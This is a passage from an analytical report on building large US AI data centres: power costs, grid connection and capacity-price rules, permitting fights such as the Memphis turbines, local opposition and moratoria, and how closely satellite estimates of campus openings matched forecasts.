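An owner who knows early that the power will be late can postpone the chips and lose the smaller sum. If the connection slips at the last moment, the owner loses the larger sum, and the chips also lose value. Depreciated evenly over six years, $30 billion of hardware loses $5 billion of value a year, whether or not it runs.

A year of electricity costs much less than a year of delay. Epoch AI's cost model implies a power bill of about $0.7 billion a year for a campus of this size, so leaving installed chips idle for a year costs as much as five years of power. The campus would use roughly 9 million megawatt-hours a year, at about $75 to $80 each. To avoid a year's delay, the owner could pay about $125 more per megawatt-hour for that year if the building would otherwise stand empty, or about $390 more if the chips were already installed, and be no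 worse off.

The same arithmetic applies to building a power plant. The campus needs a peak of up to 1.6 GW, including cooling and losses. At an illustrative $2,500 per kilowatt, a gas plant of that size would cost $4 billion, and backup units might add $1 billion. If the plant lets the campus open two years earlier and the chips have already been bought, it avoids about $7 billion of capital cost, and the owner keeps the plant. A developer who can delay buying chips saves only about $2.2 billion over the two years, so the case for on-site power is much weaker unless customers are waiting.

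### Power without the grid

On-site gas generation is the most direct way to avoid the queue for a grid connection, but high demand has led to long waits for turbines too. Quartz reports waits of up to seven years and notes that some data centres have turned to refurbished jet engines. Smaller turbines and piston engines are easier to get, though they generally burn more fuel per unit of electricity. The site also needs a gas pipeline and air permits, which can cause further delays.

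A plant that serves one customer is also less reliable than a grid. When a power station on the grid fails, hundreds of others make up the difference, while an isolated campus has to own enough spare generators or shut down some of its computers. Many developers therefore want on-site power so they can open, and a grid connection to take over later or provide backup.

PJM's rules did not say clearly how co-located loads, meaning data centres connected directly to a power plant, should pay for the grid. In December 2025 FERC found those rules unreasonable for such sites and told PJM to create new services for them. *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains the options. A campus that makes most of its own electricity can reserve a fixed, smaller amount from the grid, and PJM then plans capacity only for that amount. Another option is to take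 power only when the grid has some to spare. An interim service covers the years before grid upgrades are complete. Reserving less can spare the developer expensive upgrades and the wait for them.

Nuclear plants offer steady power, but new ones take far too long to help a campus that could open in two years, so technology companies have turned to existing and retired reactors. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019 and that its owner, Constellation, planned to restart. The reactor's 835 MW would cover about half the peak load of the example campus. A restart adds supply, but a contract with a running reactor only transfers existing electricity to the data centre, and other customers have to find replacement power.

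Batteries store electricity but don't produce it, so a four-hour battery could smooth out sudden changes in a campus's demand or carry the campus through an evening peak, but not through a week of cold weather. Batteries are most useful with a grid connection that allows interruptions.

### Cutting use when the grid is full

Utilities build power plants and lines for the few busiest hours of the year, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time. A data centre that could cut its power use during the busiest hours might therefore connect without waiting for new plants.

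In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load the US grid could take if that load were cut back when demand was high. They used nine years of hourly demand from 22 regions, which cover about 95% of the country's peak load, and assumed that each region could serve demand up to its highest past summer and winter levels. They then added a constant load to every hour and cut it back whenever total demand would have exceeded those limits. The estimate for each region was the largest addition that kept the cuts within a chosen share of the new load's yearly use.

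| Share of the new load's yearly electricity cut | New load the grid could take |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

A typical cut lasted about two hours, and the cost to a data centre looks small. Epoch AI puts the cost of a campus with 1 GW of IT power at $8.5 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of its computing wastes about $21 million and losing 1% wastes $85 million. By comparison, waiting a year costs more than $1 billion.

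But the estimate covers whole regions and leaves out the lines within them. A region can have plenty of spare power while the substation near the site has none. The estimate also leaves out power-plant failures, which tend to come in the extreme weather when cuts would be needed most. A few long cuts would also be much harder to manage than many short ones. PJM expects reserves of 14.7% above peak demand by 2028, against a target of 20%, so it may not be safe to assume that the grid can keep meeting past peaks. The 76 GW is best read as an estimate of what idle power plants could support if the wires allowed it.

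Data centres may not accept cuts to their power supply, because their customers often pay for continuous service. Backup generators help. The July disturbance showed that nearly 4 GW of data centres can leave the grid very quickly, and why operators want to control when that happens.

SPP has gone furthest in putting the idea into practice. In June 2026 FERC accepted SPP's conditional service, which lets a large load connect before there is enough generation or network capacity to guarantee its supply. SPP can interrupt that supply, and the service lasts at most seven years, so the customer has a reason to arrange permanent power.

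PJM proposed a stricter approach called "connect and manage". All large loads could connect, but those that did not bring enough new generation would have to cut their use before PJM cut anyone else's. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM and its members are still working on a way for flexible loads to connect before upgrades are finished. PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026) lists possible versions in which a site would be fully flexible, partly flexible or backed by storage.

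Texas can go further because its main grid lies largely outside FERC's authority. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers loads of 75 MW or more. The law requires developers to pay for studies and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, and leaves the detailed rules to the Texas utility commission. Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers* notes that new sites must also cut their use during grid emergencies. This rule protects the grid, but it doesn't by itself get a data centre connected sooner, as SPP's service can.

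### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM runs auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, whether or not they run. This payment is separate from the price of electricity. Every winning plant receives the same price, so a small rise in demand can increase the cost of all capacity, including that of plants built decades ago. At the latest auction's volume, each $10 increase in the price per megawatt-day adds about $505 million a year to the total cost.

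| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2bn |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7bn |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1bn |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4bn |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4bn |

The figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last three prices are at a cap that PJM agreed with the governors of its 13 states and FERC approved. PJM estimated that, without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cleared at $554.72 across most of its territory and $776.69 around Chicago, and would have been worth $13.3 billion more.

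Even at the capped price, the auction fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs to meet its reliability standard of one shortage event in ten years. PJM (2026) noted that it will operate with thinner reserves and more risk, though this does not mean blackouts will occur. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied 525 MW, while the requirement rose by about 3,600 MW. The cap protects customers now but, as PJM acknowledges, weakens the incentive to build. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are wary because nobody knows how much data-centre load will arrive or how PJM will next change its market.

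High capacity prices do little to slow data centres. At a capacity price of $325, the example campus would pay roughly $160 million to $190 million a year, about a sixth of the lower figure for the cost of a year's delay. Households have no comparable revenue to offset the increase.

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that data centres caused $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total over four auctions, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Most of the cost comes from data centres that may never open. In the previous auction, the article reports, the monitor linked $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in data-centre costs to sites that did not yet exist.

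Utilities have since lowered their large-load forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill the shortfall. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase might now be as small as 630 MW. If the analysts are right, most of the July shortfall came from data centres that the utilities no longer expect on the same schedule, but the price from that auction still stands.

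Data centres explain only part of the jump in prices. In 2025 PJM changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the capacity they could sell, and it acknowledges in its report that this caused part of the fall in supply. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reconstructs the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimates that the model's errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. That estimate depends on the paper's own reconstruction, and the firm behind it, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data and forecasts. Its estimate and the monitor's can both be partly right, since a badly designed auction makes each extra gigawatt of demand more expensive.

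### What reaches household bills

Capacity costs are only part of the cost of wholesale power, which is only part of a household's bill. But the total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose 54% in 2025, to $67 billion, according to Utility Dive. Quartz cites a Pew Research Center estimate that data centres added $9.3 billion to capacity costs in the year from June 2025. That was expected to add about $18 to the average household's monthly bill in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio. The capacity price rose by about another fifth the following year.

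$6.3 billion is about $94 a year for each of PJM's 67 million people. The average resident would pay less than that directly, because businesses and data centres pay part of it, although some of those costs reach residents through the prices of other things. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average US electricity bill by 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in central and northern Virginia. These projections depend on the same uncertain demand forecasts as PJM's auction.

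Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the wires. If the customer needs new plants and lines, whether other customers' bills rise depends on who pays for them.

In PJM, who pays for grid upgrades depends on how the data centre connects. A customer that applies directly for transmission service pays for every upgrade the grid would not otherwise have needed. When a utility adds a data centre to its existing load, the upgrades usually enter the utility's own local plan, and all the customers in its zone share the cost. Customers across PJM share the cost of some large regional lines, with half allocated by each area's share of demand and half by who uses the line. Buckeye, an electricity supplier in Ohio whose customers bear some of these costs, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth around Dominion, Virginia's main utility,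 had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment. That is $1.2 billion per GW, under 3% of the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity, so the industry could afford to pay it.

Special tariffs for large users are meant to make them pay for the grid capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it all. Virginia's regulator approved one in November 2025 that requires large customers to pay for at least 85% of the distribution and transmission capacity they contract for. A data centre that reserves 100 MW and uses only 40 MW would still pay for 85 MW of that capacity. The rule protects other customers if a campus opens late or never fills, and it discourages developers from reserving power they may not need.

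But a local tariff for wires cannot change the price set in a regional auction. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres. Bowring argues that they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys from the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own generation, and PJM to hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. His plan would also keep other customers from paying for plants that data centres turned out not to need.

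### The federal connection rules

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider standard national rules for connecting large loads. FERC did less than the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). On 18 June 2026 it instead ordered six regional grid operators to defend their current rules or change them, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case. The orders generally cover loads of at least 50 MW that connect at more than 69 kilovolts, while the original proposal had a 20 MW threshold.

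FERC wanted PJM to set out how large loads apply to connect, how engineers study them and what the loads must do once connected. It also asked for clearer upgrade costs, a standard agreement to recover those costs from the customer, and services for customers willing to cut their use. The orders don't change contracts that developers have already signed, so they should have little effect on campuses now under construction.

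The first responses were due on 17 August, but operators could ask for up to 90 more days (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). Five operators have now filed plans (Patel, 2026). PJM's is the most ambitious on speed. It would study generators and large loads together and cut the expected time from two years to one. To remove speculative projects, PJM would also ask for money and proof of readiness earlier (PJM, 2026). Other operators concentrated on flexible load, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026).

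John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, a trade group for large power customers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that PJM's plan would slow both new power plants and customer connections. A combined study should avoid duplicating work, but it also ties each project to more of the others, so a withdrawal could affect more of them. PJM's one-year target is an untested projection.

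The plans were still proposals at the start of December. Even if FERC approves PJM's plan quickly and the target is met, a data centre that applies in early 2027 would finish its study in early 2028. If its developer waited until then to order a large transformer, the transformer would arrive in mid-2030 at today's average wait.

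## Who can approve or stop a data centre?

In the United States, a data centre developer needs permission to build as well as money and a grid connection. Most of that permission comes from town councils, county boards and state agencies rather than the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) notes that no single federal process covers every project. The approvals a project needs depend on its location, how it gets its power and whether it affects wetlands or federal land.

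### The permits in order

Zoning usually comes first. A local zoning code lists what owners may build on each piece of land. If the code already allows data centres on a site, the developer needs little more than building permits and approval of the site plan. Otherwise the developer has to request a rezoning or a special permit. Elected officials normally vote on the request after a public hearing, and they can overrule the planning or zoning commission that advises them. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early survey of local opposition. The survey also covers Warrenton, Virginia, where voters in November 2024 removed every council member who had supported a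 data centre for Amazon.

State approval matters most for the power supply. The Federal Power Act leaves most decisions about where to put power plants and transmission lines to the states, so a campus that has zoning approval may still be waiting for a state ruling on a new line. FERC can overrule a state on some interstate lines, but only inside areas that the Energy Department has designated, and by December 2025 the department had not finalised any.

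The Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme requires developers to get an air permit before building anything that could emit pollution above set thresholds. The rules are strictest where the local air already fails national standards. State or local agencies issue most of these permits. They usually treat backup diesel generators as minor sources, because the generators rarely run. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025 but listed only 184 New Source Review permits for them, mostly for diesel engines. Getting a permit is much harder for a campus with its own gas plant.

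A developer who wants to fill a wetland or stream needs a permit under the Clean Water Act, usually from the US Army Corps of Engineers. The state must also certify that a federally permitted project will meet its water-quality rules, and it can block the federal permit by refusing. Power plants that discharge cooling water need a separate permit, normally from the state.

Federal environmental review applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of their own major actions, such as granting a permit, leasing land or paying for much of a project. A data centre on private land that avoids wetlands and takes its power from the grid may never need a federal review.

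| Step | Who usually decides | What the president can change |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | City or county | Nothing |
| Gas plants and transmission lines | State | Very little |
| Air permit | State or local agency | The federal rules the agency applies |
| Wetland permit | Army Corps of Engineers | Speed and scope |
| Water-quality certification | State | Very little |
| Environmental review | The federal agency involved | Speed and scope |

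### The July 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an order on 23 July 2025 to speed up federal permits for large data centres. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) covers projects that add more than 100 MW of demand or have at least $500 million committed, and any others that certain cabinet secretaries designate. It directs agencies to identify types of decision that can skip detailed environmental review, and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost doesn't trigger a review. It also tells the Army to consider a standing permit for wetland work for data centres. The Army Corps of Engineers' 2026 general permits explicitly cover data centres that fill small areas of wetland.

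The order does not override a zoning vote or a state's decision on a power line, because executive orders direct federal agencies, not state or local governments.

The main fast track is FAST-41, a programme in which the federal Permitting Council publishes a joint timetable for all the federal approvals a project needs. According to the Permitting Council's *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2026), the programme had 52 active projects in the first three months of 2026, none of them a data centre. The first data centre project joined on 2 April, more than eight months after the order, when the Permitting Council (2026) accepted two more buildings at the developer QTS's existing campus in Richmond, Virginia. QTS expects to begin construction by January 2028, up to 21 months after joining, which is long enough to build some hyperscale sites. The fast track may still have saved QTS time,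 but there is no comparable project outside it to measure against.

A much larger project followed in June. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes a planned 10 GW campus in Ohio, partly on an old Energy Department site. The Army Corps leads the federal permitting for both projects. This kind of federal help reaches only the minority of campuses that need a substantial federal approval.

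The change to air permits could affect more data centres. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance that lets developers build foundations, steel frames and outer walls before they have an air permit. They still can't install generators or turbines, or lay the foundations and pipes for them. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, a law firm's summary, estimates that this could take months off a schedule. The change helps a campus on grid power more than one that depends on its own gas plant, where the turbines are the slow part. A developer may also have spent hundreds of millions of dollars by the time the regulator decides, which makes it harder to refuse the permit.

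The EPA planned to propose a formal rule by January 2026 and finish it by September. It did not release the proposal until May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026).

### The Memphis gas turbines

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, opened its first Colossus data centre in 2024 in a former appliance factory in south-west Memphis. The grid could not supply enough power immediately, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air permits. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues those permits, considered turbines that stayed less than a year to be temporary equipment that didn't need one.

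The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group working with local residents, argued that no exemption covered turbines of that size and that together they made the site a major source of pollution. In early 2025 the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the law center published aerial and thermal images showing 35 on the site, most of them apparently running. In June the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue to enforce it, but they generally have to give 60 days' notice first.

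The county approved the 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, with limits on emissions, about a year after turbines began powering the site. Local groups appealed. A similar dispute followed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the company installed turbines for Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator also treated them as temporary. In January 2026 EPA clarified in a new rule on turbine emissions that portable turbines cannot use the exemption for movable engines, and in March Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines.

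The law requires the permit to come before the turbines. In Memphis the turbines came first because the agency that could have stopped them decided it didn't need to. Opponents had to go through notices, appeals and courts while the site kept running. The dispute led to a permit with emission limits and became the best-known case in a national movement against data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the current opposition to the Black-led groups that fought the Memphis site.

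### What residents object to

Complaints are similar almost everywhere and concern electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland, according to The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects*. Residents also resent tax breaks and secrecy. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that undisclosed terms and nondisclosure agreements with local officials have led some states to restrict such agreements.

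Residents in PJM's territory have a good case against data centres over electricity bills, though the size of the effect is disputed and the industry has promised to cover its own costs. The case over water depends on the cooling system. Cooling towers evaporate large amounts, while a closed loop that rejects heat through dry coolers consumes very little. But dry coolers generally need more electricity in hot weather, so a developer who uses them to answer objections about water can strengthen objections about power.

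Noise comes mainly from fans and chillers, which run day and night, and from generators. Distance reduces the noise most. Near Richmond, Virginia, the developer DC Blox withdrew a plan for 195,000 square feet of data centre after complaints about noise and appearance. It then proposed a single-storey building a third the size, farther from homes and on land that needed no rezoning.

The industry's strongest local argument is tax revenue. Abilene expects its campus to be a large taxpayer even after the abatements, and a data centre adds no pupils to local schools. Jobs are a weaker argument. The developer Related Digital promised about 2,500 construction jobs and 450 permanent ones at its campus in Saline Township, Michigan. Fortune puts the project's cost at $16 billion, or more than $35 million per permanent job.

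Hyperscalers also reply that America needs these sites to stay ahead of China in AI (凤凰网, *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置*, 2026). That may be true, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who live next to the generators. Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind a proposed $100 billion campus in Utah, has claimed that Chinese money funds some of the opposition. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, found that experts saw little evidence for this.

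Opposition to data centres comes from both parties. Data Center Watch's early survey found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans. A Gallup poll cited by Fortune found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant.

### How much has opposition stopped?

Most published figures on opposition to data centres come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, which sells its detailed reports. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements for projects that met organised opposition, then add up the investment developers announced for them.

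| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156bn |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130bn |
| April to June 2026 | About 45 | $68bn |

The project count for 2025 comes from Fortune and the value from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, which also gives $152 billion for the same year. The later rows come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A few very large projects can greatly change a quarter's total. In April to June 2025, for example, 20 projects accounted for $98 billion, more than the total for the 45 projects in the same months of 2026.

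"Blocked or delayed" also covers very different outcomes. Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if its timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. In its early survey, which lists projects individually, the blocked projects totalled $18 billion, of which $14 billion was a single campus near Phoenix, Arizona, that the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later Tract announced a similar project in the same area, with the mayor's support. The delayed projects included the Fort Worth campus, whose zoning the council had already approved, and a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that had won its vote 3–2.

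Data Center Watch itself warns that opposition is rarely the only reason a project stalls, and that problems with power, equipment and money also contribute. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) includes a February forecast that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late because of problems with power and grid equipment as well as local resistance.

Counts of cancelled projects are smaller and easier to interpret. Fortune reported more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025 and six in 2024. If Fortune and Data Center Watch counted the same kinds of project, most of the 75 in that quarter were only delayed. Relae, which tracks projects that community pressure has stopped, counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and valued them at $64 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026)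 breaks the 16 down into seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers.

So far the industry has absorbed these losses. Fortune put blocked projects at between 8% and 20% of one year's capital spending, which probably overstates the loss, since developers would have spent the money over several years. Construction in the main American markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of capacity there was vacant, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). A developer refused in one county can often apply in another.

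That works only while the next county is willing. Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833, in 49 states, three months later. By the end of June it counted 843, with groups in every state except Hawaii.

### Ballots and moratoria

Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by 4 November 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, according to a count from the election site Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). In some places voters approved new restrictions, and in others they rejected proposals that would have encouraged building. Mahoney names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win on election day.

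The 46-to-1 result overstates national opposition, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. More than half of the measures Mahoney covered were citizens' initiatives. Polls also show opposition, but by a smaller margin. Data Center Watch found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides contests between candidates.

Councils and legislatures have also turned to moratoria, which are temporary legal halts on new data-centre approvals. Lawmakers proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states in early 2026, but most moratoria in force are local.

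| Place | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York | One-year pause on permits for large data centres | In force |
| Maine | Ban on new sites above 20 MW until late 2027 | Failed, one House vote short |
| Oklahoma | Statewide moratorium | Failed |
| Texas | Governor's pause on grid connections, with an audit of projects | Ordered in summer 2026 |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18-month pause | Adopted in June 2026 |
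| Independence County, Arkansas | Pause until 2031, citing water supply | Adopted in August 2026 |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 18-month pause | Failed on a 6–6 tie; a 135-day pause passed 7–5 |
| Boise, Idaho | Pause on very large data centres | Adopted in November 2026 |

Many of these places had no project to stop. Boise had no applications when its mayor proposed the pause. Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion campus in a neighbouring town in Minnesota. A town gives up little by passing a moratorium this early, and it gains time to write rules on noise, water and distance from homes before a developer acquires rights under the old ones.

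A state can stop a project without using zoning rules. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott's order applied to the grid connection, which every large campus there needs unless it generates all its own power.

Some of the Democrats who will lead House committees from January 2027, including Jim McGovern of the Rules Committee, have called for a national moratorium. A bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so it has little chance of becoming law before 2029.

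### When a refusal doesn't hold

In September 2025 the township board in Saline, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre campus that Related Digital was developing for Oracle and OpenAI. Fortune wrongly described this as a vote by residents. Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Michigan law restricts a community's power to use zoning to ban a type of land use entirely when there is a demonstrated need for it. The township, which had a small budget and faced a long case against a rich opponent, settled in October. The settlement let the project go ahead in return for payments and conditions on the site, and work began soon afterwards.

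TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers elsewhere are suing over local refusals and have started to win. A council is therefore in a stronger legal position if it changes its code before anyone applies, which is another reason for the early moratoria. Peculiar, Missouri, nearly did this in October 2024, when it removed data centres from its zoning ordinance while a $1.5 billion proposal was still under review.

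### National decisions in other countries

In several smaller countries a national authority decides how much data-centre capacity to allow, so a developer refused there can't simply move the project to the next county. Ireland limited capacity through the grid, with the halt on new connections around Dublin and the later rule on generation and storage. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council also refused Google planning permission for another data centre, partly because the grid lacked capacity.

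The Dutch government used land-use rules to restrict large data centres. In December 2021 the local council in Zeewolde approved a very large campus planned by Meta. The project became a national controversy, and opponents won the next local election. In February 2022 the government paused new hyperscale sites for nine months, and Meta gave up its plan that summer. National rules now confine data centres above 10 hectares and 70 MW to a few locations in the north.

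Singapore has little land and imports nearly all its fuel. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 through a competition in which applicants had to show high energy efficiency and economic benefit. The government awarded about 80 MW to four winners in 2023 and announced at least 300 MW more in 2024. That total is less than a third of the IT power now running at Colossus 2, so Singapore's method suits a government that wants limited capacity and can choose who builds it.

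Ministers have used national powers to approve data centres in England that local councils refused. The government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and ministers took over several contested applications. In 2025 they approved one of these, a campus on a former landfill site at Iver, west of London, against the council's wishes. Campaigners challenged the decision in court, arguing that ministers had not properly assessed the project's environmental effects. In early 2026 the government conceded that the approval was flawed.

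## How much of the planned private capacity has opened, and how fast?

A campus with money, power and permits can still open late or smaller than promised. By December 2026 the largest private campuses in the United States had several gigawatts running, mostly a few months behind forecast. Many other projects due in 2026 had shown no sign of construction at the start of that year.

The best public evidence on individual sites comes from Epoch AI's database, which covered 13 American sites in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites around the world, with an estimated 44% of global AI computing.

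### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites through news, company announcements and other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators and a substation. Free low-resolution images are available every few days and show when crews clear land and finish roofs. Sharper commercial images show the cooling units, and sometimes the number of fans on each.

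Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much computing the site can run. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. To estimate a site's IT power, Epoch AI multiplies that capacity by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model predicted a capacity of 210.5 MW for seven cooling towers, compared with about 212 MW calculated from the water flow in the permit.

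Most checks are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. This range overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same comparisons. A better guide is the wider figure, that four-fifths of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, because it had mistaken dry coolers for cooling towers. It now puts the building at 369 MW of IT power.

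Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. Epoch AI had six sources for Abilene, which implied 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and settled on 147 MW. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling units, so Epoch AI relies much more on permits and chip counts at those sites.

Opening dates are harder to establish than size. By default, Epoch AI assumes a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if power or cooling equipment is still missing. New information can move these dates by months. In April 2026, after Oracle disclosed how little was running at Abilene, Epoch AI moved the expected opening of the last buildings there from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

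### From cleared land to a gigawatt

The table measures each site's time from the date when satellite images or permits first show land clearing or building work. The last column converts IT power to facility power with Epoch AI's usual ratios, except at Abilene, where it uses 147 MW per building.

| Site | Work began | First computing | 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | August 2024 (4 months) | Not reached; 340 MW of IT power at full size |
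| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | By mid-June 2026 (16 months) |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | About November 2026 (29 months) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 (30 months) | Not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 (33 months) | Not reached |

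Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first 100,000 H100-equivalents in the former Electrolux factory in Memphis to 2 September 2024, about four months after work began. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the site as built from scratch in 122 days, but the factory already existed. The site reached its full 340 MW in July 2025. That autumn it lost about a fifth of its capacity for several weeks while crews replaced its chillers with cooling towers.

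Expectations for Colossus 2 were even higher. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that the site had reached 200 MW in six months, against about 15 months for similar projects, and could reach a gigawatt three months later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that chillers for 200 MW were in place after six months, but the gas turbines were not fully connected and the first cluster started in October. Reaching a gigawatt took about eight months more, which is still faster than any other site in the table.

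Amazon's reported build time for New Carlisle also depends on which start date is used. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says that construction began in September 2024, that seven buildings were running within seven months, and that the campus was "fully operational" in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* shows crews clearing the land in February 2024 and only those seven of the 30 planned buildings running in October 2025. Amazon then opened nine more by late March 2026 and, on Epoch AI's estimate, another two in October. The next phase is due in 2028.

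Microsoft (2026) announced in June that it had completed its first Fairwater building in Wisconsin ahead of schedule, two years after announcing the project. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the land clearing to ten months before the project was announced. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025 and now plans to complete a second facility in 2028. Epoch AI projects that the second building will open in February 2027, based partly on a March 2025 statement from Microsoft. Microsoft's date is safer to use, unless the two sources are describing different buildings.

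### Forecasts and results

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026.

| Site | Forecast | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | March |
| Colossus 2 | February | By mid-June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March, borderline | Not reached; 0.76 to 0.89 GW |
| Prometheus | May | Not reached; 0.81 to 0.95 GW |
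| Stargate Abilene | July | About November |

Three of the five sites were two to four months late, and the other two probably fell short of 1 GW. The power ranges for those two come from multiplying their IT power by 1.2 to 1.4, and errors in the IT power figures could put either site above 1 GW. Still, these should have been easy forecasts, because Epoch AI made them two to eight months ahead, when all five sites were well under way.

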